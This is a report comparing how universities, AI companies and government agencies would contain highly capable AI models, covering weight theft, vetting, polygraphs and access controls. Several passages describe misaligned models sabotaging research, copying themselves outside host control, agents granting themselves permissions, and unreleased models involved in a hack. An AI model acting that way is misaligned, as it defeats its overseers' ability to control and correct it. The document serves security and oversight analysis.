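# How the type of host institution shapes containment of highly capable AI models

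## What containment means and who could host the models

Training a highly capable AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The host institution is the organisation that keeps the weights on its computers, decides who may use the model and for what, and monitors what the model does while it runs. Containment is the host's task of restricting the model, its weights and the knowledge needed to rebuild them to the people, systems and uses it has authorised.

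Universities, commercial AI companies, and intelligence or defence agencies could all host highly capable models. A physics department and a signals intelligence agency, for example, differ in whom they hire, what they secure and which lapses they punish. These differences may affect the chance of a dangerous model getting out less than one would expect, if the outcome depends mostly on the budget and skill of the particular security team. The effect also depends on what counts as a containment failure, since a host can lose control of a model without anybody stealing it.

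### Four ways to fail

Security specialists have analysed theft of a model's weights in more detail than any other containment failure. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed some thirty experts, explains that a thief avoids the cost of training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model whose weights one already has cost, by RAND's estimate, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief would also need the architecture, the structure that the weights fill in, but might work it out from the weights themselves. After that, nobody can monitor or restrict the copy. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. However, the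 weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the most advanced of its day, run to terabytes, which makes their transfer easier to notice or block.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that would let someone else build a comparable model, have no such protection. RAND points out that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers and researchers need to know it. Delaney and Acharya (2025) recount in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, lists such research and software as critical assets alongside the weights.

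A host can also lose control of a model without any human adversary. Models now work as agents that run code and use networks, and an agent can act outside the environment or permissions its host gave it. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), unreleased models were behind the hack of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat, because it might sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the host's control. They expect defences against foreign states to address much of this threat, though their first draft has no measures specific to it. Delaney and Acharya describe a slower version, in which a model that helps train its successors passes on subtle biases that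 compound over time, without anything crossing a network boundary.

The host's own authorised people can misuse a model without a break-in or a leak. Some of the models that companies keep for internal work make this easier because they may never refuse an authorised user's request. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on company security, lists several kinds. "Helpful-only" models lack the usual safeguards so that staff can use them in safety tests. Researchers train "model organisms" to behave dangerously in order to study the behaviour. Developers also tune some models on hazardous material, such as biological data, to find out how far a dangerous skill could go.

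Measures against one kind of failure can leave another unaddressed or make it worse. An air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside, hinders thieves and misbehaving AI agents but does not stop a director from using the model for private purposes. Giving fewer people access reduces the number of potential thieves, but it also reduces the number of people who might witness misuse.

### What each kind of host rewards

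University academics earn posts, grants and standing by publishing results for others to read and check, and students and visitors who leave after a few years do much of the laboratory work. For algorithmic insights, this is close to the opposite of containment, because universities exist to share such insights. The same openness brings early outside criticism, which helps when the danger is a flaw that insiders have missed.

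Companies reward products and speed. They have a commercial reason to guard their models' weights, but Delaney and Acharya argue that the market still produces too little security. Protection against the strongest states would cost more than any single company could afford, isolated networks would slow development and deter recruits, and repairs to shared open-source software help rivals as much as the company that pays for them. RAND adds that customers expect to reach a commercial model online at any hour, so its developer cannot simply disconnect it from the internet. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow down or hold back even when that hurts its business, and pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. The employees' anonymous worries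 and the company's press statement are both weak evidence, but both suggest that the pressure is commercial.

Government agencies reward staff for serving the mission and for keeping the secrets it requires. They can investigate their staff far more deeply than a private employer can, and prosecutors can send leakers to prison. But the mission also encourages agencies to use the models. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the US military wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records that his outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Such a request can be legitimate, because ordinary military questions about weapons resemble those that a public chatbot should refuse. However, refusals are one of the few barriers to misuse by authorised users, and without them the host has to rely on supervision.

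Secrecy also reduces productivity. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said they got as much done in twenty minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox. Such restrictions may well help containment, but they also give busy people a reason to work around them.

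### Mixed forms

Many real organisations combine these types. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, belongs to the US Department of Energy, but a contractor called Triad National Security runs it, and two of Triad's three members are university systems. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory had moved to a classified network earlier that year. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes the underlying agreement. OpenAI would work with Microsoft to deploy the model, and researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. Because a model on a closed network needs its weights there too, a company's weights sat inside a government laboratory run by a contractor. OpenAI also kept its own copy and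 the knowledge of how to make another, so a thief could steal the weights from either the laboratory or the company.

At a university-affiliated defence centre, the university employs the staff and the defence department is the main customer. The largest in the United States is the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University. Many of its staff hold security clearances (government permission to receive classified information, granted after an investigation) and do secret work at a site separate from the Baltimore campus. A university hosting a frontier model would probably want to keep it somewhere like this. Any assessment of universities as hosts therefore has to specify which part of the university would hold the model.

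Agencies now usually get frontier models from companies with classified contracts. Albon (2025) reported awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that contract records show all four working closely with the military. The arrangement can break down over who sets the rules. Anthropic insisted on terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected the terms, holding that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes", and designated the company a supply chain risk. Vincent reported that by September 2026 the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other vendors' models.

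The dispute shows that "authorised use" can be ambiguous. The same act, with the same weights, could be misuse under Anthropic's terms and authorised under the Pentagon's. Keeping a model within authorised uses is only as good a safeguard as the authorisation itself, and when one organisation builds a model and another runs it, both can claim the right to authorise its uses.

Government AI testing institutes examine frontier models built by others. The British institute studies cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour, and has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It has become a template for other countries, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and Australia opened its own centre in 2026. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates models before release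 under voluntary arrangements with companies. These bodies mostly depend on access that a company grants, and they become full hosts only if a company hands over the weights.

### Who holds the models in December 2026

Companies hold nearly all highly capable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI selects for technical advance, historical importance or citations. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, 87 came from industry, five from industry-academic collaborations, and one from academia alone. The list is not exhaustive, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Since 2014, Google has produced 191 such models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the most prolific universities, have produced 26 each. No government agency has publicly announced a frontier model of its own. Outsiders cannot rule out a secret one, but the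 Pentagon runs commercial models even on its classified systems.

Mills reported in November 2026, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Staff at both companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use because they might be too dangerous to release. Delaney and Acharya had described a commercial motive for the same choice a year earlier, because a company that alone has a model able to speed up research gains little by selling it to competitors. Under either motive, outsiders see the least of the models that most need containing. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face hack supports this.

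University researchers mostly work with open-weight models, which anyone may download; company models, which they access through an online interface; and smaller models that they train themselves. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, securing particular copies no longer has any value. A university that runs an open-weight model therefore has no theft of weights to prevent, though it may still have insights worth stealing. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits this to careful pruning and selection of training data, and universities could develop similar methods. But because universities have so few frontier models, the evidence on how they would contain a dangerous one has to come largely from how they have handled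 other secrets and hazards.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual measure for comparing hosts' protection is the scale RAND published in 2024. It grades a system by the strongest attacker the system should withstand.

| Level | Attack that the system should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no specific target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
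| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the strongest states put first |

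An insider is a person with authorised access who could steal, leak or sabotage, deliberately or through carelessness. The scale includes insiders only from SL3 up, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The wording is also weaker for SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas one could "plausibly" claim that a system at SL5 does. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public and up to $1 billion to spend over several years. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

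RAND's experts agreed closely about the lower security levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The scale also covers less than containment, because RAND designed it for the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excluded misuse through legitimate access. A host could reach SL5 and still lose its algorithmic insights when an employee leaves, or let an authorised official use the model for a forbidden purpose.

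### Why counting leaks does not rank the hosts

Every kind of host has a record of breaches. RAND's list of victims that had invested heavily in security includes several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. Comparing hosts by their number of breaches would mislead, partly because they hold different secrets. An agency that classifies most of its work has far more to lose than a university, which cannot leak what it has already published.

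Host institutions also face different attackers. Foreign intelligence services reserve their best operations for the targets they value most, which for decades meant governments and now includes AI companies. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. This threatens companies and universities but not government agencies, which are part of that state.

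Public records miss many losses. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The number of known losses is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the share of those successes that are detected and disclosed. Only the share that succeed measures containment. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agency faces 200 serious attempts a year, stops 99 per cent of them and makes half of its losses public. It would have one known loss. A university that faces five attempts, stops three and makes half of its losses public would also have one, although an attempt there is forty times as likely to succeed.

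Leaks can be hard to attribute to one kind of host. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Delaney and Acharya mention this among the dangers to companies, but it could equally count as a government failure. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, which is a lapse in containment whether or not anyone copied the weights. A fairer method is to compare how each kind of host handles one task at a time, such as noticing that an employee is copying files, against attackers of similar strength.

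## Screening people before they get access

Governments have a clear advantage in screening applicants because they have greater power to investigate them, but this advantage may help less than it seems. In 2013 Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure studied more than 100 cases of insiders who had harmed their employers. About 6 per cent had joined intending to do so, while roughly three-quarters had decided on their own to do so after joining. Most had no plan to hide when they applied, so screening could at best have found weaknesses that mattered later, such as heavy debts.

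### The US clearance process

A person can apply for a US security clearance only if they need classified information for a particular job and a government agency sponsors them, as RAND explains in another report. A company can put its staff forward only if it has classified contracts, however dangerous its models are.

The applicant then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and mental health. Deliberately lying on the form is a federal crime. Investigators compare the answers with other evidence. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* lists a credit check, a search of other agencies' files, confirmation of past jobs, degrees and addresses, and interviews with the applicant and their friends, neighbours, supervisors and co-workers. Some agencies add a psychological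 examination or a polygraph (lie detector) test, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks about crimes, drugs, espionage and leaks.

Finally, an adjudicator weighs the file against thirteen published guidelines. Their subjects include allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct, misuse of computers and the handling of protected information. Each guideline also lists mitigating facts. If an applicant is paying off a debt that began with an illness, it counts for much less than a gambling debt. Publishing the criteria lets applicants contest a refusal, but it also lets foreign intelligence services see what kind of candidate is likely to pass.

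Passing the screening only makes a person eligible for access. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) stresses that a clearance alone does not give anyone access to classified material.

### Waiting times and numbers

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the government's background investigations. Between April and June 2026, its investigations took an average of 82 days for high-risk posts, which include those needing Top Secret clearance, and 57 days for moderate-risk posts, which include those needing Secret clearance. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which runs the vetting reforms that the report tracks.

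The full wait for a clearance is much longer. According to official figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, contractors' staff waited an average of 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret. For Top Secret, adjudication now takes longer than the investigation, at 126 days against 97, and the opening paperwork takes another 20. The intelligence agencies quote nine to twelve months for their own process.

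Older figures for clearance times are unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined records from seven agencies for *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) and found that 86 per cent of the timeliness data was inaccurate. It concluded that much of the information given to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 had understated the wait. Officials had also long reported only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. By that method, the 82 days for high-risk investigations would have been 67. The trend in 2026 is probably real, though, since the same method gave 157 days in the summer of 2025.

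Automation may shorten the wait further. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official described using AI for many very small decisions that then go up to a human. The official said this in June 2026, in the same quarter as the 82-day average, so the "months to hours" claim can apply to only some checks or some cases.

Many government workers start before their vetting ends. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of people in vetting can begin work on a preliminary decision, after officials have looked at their forms, fingerprints and a few high-yield records. Only about half of agencies supplied data, and the figure includes many low-risk jobs. Still, it suggests that agencies under pressure to fill posts,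 like companies, let people in before they have finished checking them.

Clearances are also common. GAO counted 5.4 million people eligible for classified information or a sensitive post in October 2022. For the Defense Department alone, ClearanceJobs reported about 5.5 million eligible people by early fiscal year 2026, of whom between 2.2 and 2.4 million had access. That count omits four of the department's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency. In a population of this size, some people will betray their employer, as Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira did while holding Top Secret clearances. An agency that hosted a dangerous model could not rely on clearances alone and would have to choose carefully which cleared people to give access.

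### Checks that continue after hiring

Until recently, the government reinvestigated people with security clearances about every five years. It has largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records throughout a person's employment and raise an alert when something new appears. DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

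Alerts are useful only if someone investigates them. The Performance Accountability Council reported that the backlog of uninvestigated alerts grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter, and it rated the government's progress on managing risk as "poor". Contractors at a meeting covered by ClearanceJobs complained that they had no reliable timetable for resolving such cases. Some of the people flagged continue to work in trusted positions while their cases are open. Automated checks are much better at finding an arrest or a bankruptcy than a change of loyalty, which leaves no public record.

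Nuclear work has stricter rules. The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers people with access to nuclear weapons or weapons material, and the Defense Department has a similar programme for its own nuclear personnel. Participants need a security clearance and must also be recertified every year. A supervisor reviews their conduct, medical staff assess their physical and mental health, and a security official checks their file before a manager renews their certification. They also take random drug and alcohol tests throughout the year and must report worrying signs in themselves and their colleagues. A manager can immediately take somebody off sensitive duties for reasons that involve no fault, such as a bereavement or a new medicine.

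The screening used in nuclear programmes is probably the best existing template for people who could copy a dangerous model's weights, because it checks whether they are fit for the work now as well as whether they were trustworthy when they applied. It is also intrusive and expensive. The nuclear programmes can demand so much partly because they cover few people, and because there is hardly anywhere else to do the same work, whereas an AI researcher who dislikes yearly psychological assessments can move to a competitor.

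### The polygraph and the rarity of spies

Any test for spies faces the difficulty that nearly everybody who takes it is innocent. The US National Academies worked through an example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence that the Department of Energy had asked for. Suppose that 10,000 employees take a polygraph and 10 of them are spies. The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if one picked a spy and an innocent employee at random, the test would rate the spy as more deceptive nine times in ten. This is slightly better than the typical result in the studies it reviewed. If the examiners set the threshold to catch 80 per cent of the spies, they get these results:

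| | Spies | Innocent employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Pass the test | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The test flags 80 per cent of spies but also 16 per cent of innocent people, and there are 999 innocent people for every spy. The chance that somebody who fails is a spy is therefore (0.8 × 0.001) ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999), or about 0.5 per cent. The rate of false alarms would have to drop from 16 per cent to 0.08 per cent for even half of the people who fail the test to be spies. Examiners can flag fewer innocent people by requiring stronger signs of deception, but at the threshold where only 39 innocent people fail, 8 of the 10 spies pass.

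Passing is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. Before the test, each employee had a one in 1,000 chance of being a spy, and after a pass the chance is about one in 4,200. That is an improvement, but the test does harm if supervisors then stop watching employees who passed. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while selling secrets to Moscow.

Agencies that use the polygraph reply that it frightens off some bad candidates and leads others to confess. The committee accepted that the test may do both, as long as people believe it works, but still judged it too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees. Other methods have had less scrutiny. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published in 2025 by the British defence institute RUSI, two specialists wrote that many personnel-security practices have "little solid basis in evidence".

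Screening for warning signs that many innocent people share, such as debts or relatives abroad, flags many innocent applicants. This is much less of a problem with facts that an employer can verify. Few honest applicants carry a forged degree or somebody else's passport, so careful checks can catch impostors without flagging hundreds of innocent people. A host with limited powers therefore gains more from confirming who applicants are and what they have done than from trying to predict their loyalty.

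### The theft of the clearance files

Thorough screening also creates a store of sensitive records that the screening body has to protect. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most clearance investigations, disclosed that intruders had copied the background-investigation records of 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had been investigated, and most of the rest were their spouses or partners, who had never asked for a clearance. The stolen data included 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, and the personnel records of 4.2 million people were stolen in a related breach. US officials privately blamed China, which denied that its government was responsible.

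The files held SF-86 answers about debts, drug use, mental health and foreign relatives, which would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach and what pressure to use. They could also expose intelligence officers under diplomatic cover, because a spy could look for embassy staff missing from the State Department's records. The *Washington Post* reported that the CIA withdrew officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution.

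A smaller collection of screening answers at an AI company could be more dangerous per person, because it would describe exactly the people who can access the model's weights. A company that asked its staff such questions would have to guard the answers about as well as it guards the model.

### What a company may check

Private employers have much weaker powers. They can confirm identities, degrees and past jobs, search court records and talk to referees, but they generally cannot search the FBI's criminal files or intelligence holdings. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most of them from giving applicants lie-detector tests, though it exempts government agencies and lets the government test some contractors' staff. Disability law restricts medical and psychological questions, which would make the nuclear programmes' yearly assessments hard to copy. Under the Fair Credit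 Reporting Act, an employer that buys a background report must get the applicant's written permission first, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

Most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where state law further limits screening. Employers there may not ask most applicants about past cannabis use, a subject that the SF-86 covers, unless the job requires a federal background check or clearance. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), California law also requires employers that commission reports on applicants from outside investigators to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, and applicants may request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because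 nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

His objection is reasonable when the subject really is a spy. But if such assessments produce anything like the polygraph's share of false alarms, nearly all the people who ask for their reports will be innocent, and some will be able to point out mistakes. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a small set of AI jobs. Either change would help companies catch more spies but make it harder for wrongly rejected applicants to contest the decision.

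The federal government sorts national-security posts into three levels by the damage their holders could do, under the rules in the eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private substitute for clearances in their March 2026 SL5 draft. It has five "sensitivity levels", from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. Staff at every level would complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form but limited to sources that a private employer may lawfully use.

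| Level | Screening | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Private SF-86 and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Ordinary confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86, plus verified interviews with the person and their referees | Give notice of travel; accept that critical actions need a second person |
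| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Follow special rules for custodians; accept restrictions after leaving |

A move to a more sensitive job or a warning from monitoring would also trigger new screening. Screening every 13 months would be more frequent than the government's old reinvestigations, but each round would draw on the same limited records. A foreign intelligence service that had built a convincing past for its agent could therefore expect it to hold up as well in later rounds as in the first. The restrictions on former staff could also conflict with California's ban on most non-compete agreements.

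Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is "inherently limited", and list among their open questions whether it can ever be enough against the strongest states. They write that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Some companies already have classified contracts, but clearing employees to see government secrets does not oblige the government to vet everyone who can access the company's own model weights.

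### Company practice in 2026

AI companies have begun to hire people who used to do this work for the state. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation, which found that Anthropic had recruited people from the intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles. In 2025, OpenAI made an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years its head of corporate security. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly, but outsiders have no published standard or test results to judge that by.

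Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market listing documents that it has been, and expects to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". This had already happened, unlike many of the risks companies list in such filings. The best-documented cases elsewhere involve North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under stolen American identities. In 2024 the security-training firm KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired one after four video interviews and a background check, which he passed because the identity belonged to a real person. KnowBe4 caught him when his new company laptop began loading malware.

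Companies can do much about this without new legal powers, for example by meeting every recruit in person and comparing their face with their documents. The filing also warns that states and competitors may pressure employees after they join. That is harder to act on, because such an employee could honestly pass every check when hired.

### Foreign employees

An agency that requires security clearances rules out nearly all foreign staff, because with rare exceptions only US citizens can hold one. A frontier AI company that copied the rule would lose many of its best people. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some of them have since become citizens, so the rule would exclude fewer than that. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic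 obtained approval for 219 workers on H-1B visas, which are for foreigners in specialised jobs, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026.

US export law applies even if these employees never leave California. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Citizens, permanent residents and recognised refugees do not count as foreign persons. For decades, chipmakers and aerospace firms have complied through technology control plans, which specify who may access which technology and how the employer checks. AI complicates compliance because a model can produce controlled information on request. An employee who tests an unreleased model's knowledge of weapons might receive such information, so Just Security recommends that companies log the inputs and outputs of their internal models.

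On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that under the rule it needed a licence to release its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. *The Information* reported that officials had earlier proposed banning foreign employees' access to frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter, had instead offered willing companies government help with vetting personnel.

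Nationality is a poor test of whether a researcher is vulnerable to pressure from the Chinese state, though the pressure is real. China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to assist its intelligence services, and a researcher with parents in China has something to lose by refusing. But a ban based on nationality would miss a naturalised American whose parents also live there, and it would exclude a very large number of innocent people. In one survey that Just Security cites, 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences had taken their first degrees in China. A ban would also send some of them to work for the state whose spying it was meant to hinder.

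Just Security proposes screening people by their conduct instead. Arms-export rules already allow some employers to screen foreign staff for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing financial ties there. Most employees would need only a basic check. Those who test unreleased models would need a closer one, and the few who could move weights or switch off safeguards would need something close to a clearance investigation. This is fairer than a ban and probably more effective, but it depends on information about foreign contacts that companies mostly lack and the government may have. It also cannot settle every case, because the exceptions that let nationals of partner countries work with some controlled technology have no equivalent for Chinese nationals, and the policy under the arms rules is to refuse them licences. A company would have to keep those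 employees away from some weapons-related tests altogether.

Having the government vet a company's researchers is risky if the two are in dispute, because the administration can also decide which researchers to keep out. Rahman reports that Anthropic told investors its political positions could bring "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

### Universities

US policy discourages universities from screening people for most research. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985, remains in force. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and directs that these results stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the work. The directive leaves little middle ground between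 open and classified research, which is roughly where an unclassified but dangerous model would fall.

Export law also treats open and secret research differently. Technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish falls outside the Commerce Department's controls, so a laboratory can share it with students of any nationality. A university that decided to keep a model's weights secret would lose this exemption for the weights. If the weights or the related know-how were on a control list, the university would need licences for some of its own students and staff, and so would have to screen people it had never needed to screen.

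Later rules increased scrutiny of researchers' foreign ties. National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), issued in January 2021, requires applicants for federal research funding to disclose foreign appointments, funding and other commitments. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must run research-security programmes covering cybersecurity, foreign travel and training. A 2022 law bars members of certain foreign talent-recruitment schemes from federally funded projects. These measures help funding agencies find undisclosed conflicts of interest, but they rely mostly on researchers' own disclosures and involve nothing like a clearance investigation of everyone in a laboratory.

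Students are harder to screen than staff. Universities admit them for academic promise, usually without a background investigation, and they may join a research group within months. More than half of US doctorates in computer science go to students on temporary visas. Civil-rights law bars universities that take federal money from discriminating by national origin. Consular officers check foreign students before granting visas, and since 2020 they have been able to refuse graduate students with links to China's military-related technology programmes, but these checks don't cover American students.

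Attempts to make up for limited screening through the courts have gone badly. Under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department prosecuted several academics for hiding ties to China. It dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a trial. Many researchers of Chinese origin concluded that ordinary collaboration could put them under suspicion, which would make them less likely to report a worrying contact to a security office.

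A university could avoid many of these problems by keeping a dangerous model in a separate defence laboratory, like the one at Johns Hopkins, and staffing the laboratory with cleared citizens. The university would need a government sponsor for the clearances, and its recruits could expect to wait as long for them as any other contractor's. This arrangement would also exclude most of the doctoral students who might otherwise have done the work.

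## Restricting what each insider can reach

Most insiders who harm an employer decide to do so after passing screening, so a host has to assume that a few of its trusted people will turn against it. But it can limit how much any one of them could take.

### Need-to-know, compartments and the two-person rule

Under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared person may see information only if their task requires it. The official or manager responsible for the material usually judges whether it does. The rule weakens when they have no reason to refuse, because turning down a colleague is awkward and approving the request has no immediate downside.

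Compartments make the rule more formal. The host divides its secrets into named groups, keeps a list of who may see each group, and has everyone added to a list sign a separate secrecy agreement. US intelligence agencies do this with their most sensitive material and "read in" people to one compartment at a time. Someone with a Top Secret clearance may not know a given compartment exists.

Least privilege applies the same idea to computer accounts. Each account can open only the files and run only the commands that its owner's work requires, and a stricter version grants powerful permissions only while a job needs them. The principle covers software as well as staff. An AI agent with permission to manage access controls, for example, could give itself every other permission. Anthropic uses its Mythos Preview model heavily as an agent for internal work, but according to its *Alignment Risk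 Update* (2026), the model "does not have permission to manage access controls".

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action or be present in a sensitive place. The US armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons and require each person to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. That requirement is hard to meet in AI work, where the second person may have to approve hundreds of lines of code that a colleague or a model wrote.

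Suppose one custodian of the weights in 100 is corrupt, and the system picks the second approver at random. If honest approvers check every request, a corrupt custodian succeeds only when the second approver is also corrupt, or one time in 100. If honest approvers grant one request in five without checking it, the corrupt custodian succeeds about 21 per cent of the time (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2). The federal standard that Thiergart and colleagues adapt for AI companies suggests rotating the duty between people, which makes collusion harder but doesn't reduce carelessness.

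### One request for weights at three hosts

A researcher who studies how a dangerous model stores information about pathogens needs access to its weights, because a chat window would show her only the model's answers.

No agency has published its procedure for such a request, but the way agencies handle other secrets gives a fair idea of it. To join a US special access programme, a defence project with extra secrecy rules, she would need a sponsor to explain on a form why her work requires it. A security officer would check her clearance and record, and a designated official would decide. If approved, she would sign an agreement, attend a briefing and go on the access list.

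The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues borrows from government practice and adds controls on what she could do next. Two people would have to authorise any operation on the weights, at least one of them a custodian at the highest sensitivity level. Software could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone. She could not type commands freely on the machines that hold the weights, since all code there must first pass tests and receive a digital signature. Unless she held the highest level herself, a custodian would escort her throughout and log her activities. Investigators could later establish who sponsored, approved and accompanied her, and what code she ran.

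At a company, she would probably file a request in an internal system, and the team responsible for the model would approve it. The system would give her account temporary permission, and a second employee would authorise the sensitive step. Anthropic lists two-party authorisation among its protections for weights, along with limits on outgoing data and controls on the software that staff computers can run. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the data limits are enforced in the network, whereas SL4 requires them in hardware. The company's records would be electronic and easy to search, perhaps easier than an agency's.

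However, everyone who approves the request works for a firm that wants the experiment finished, and its executives can change the rules. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. This is difficult for any company because the engineers who would have to refuse the chief executive are the chief executive's employees.

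In a typical university group, the professor would approve access by email, and the computing cluster's administrator would give the researcher's account permission to read the folder. Clusters usually record log-ins and computing jobs, but fewer record which files a user opened. Often nothing stops the researcher from copying the folder to a laptop.

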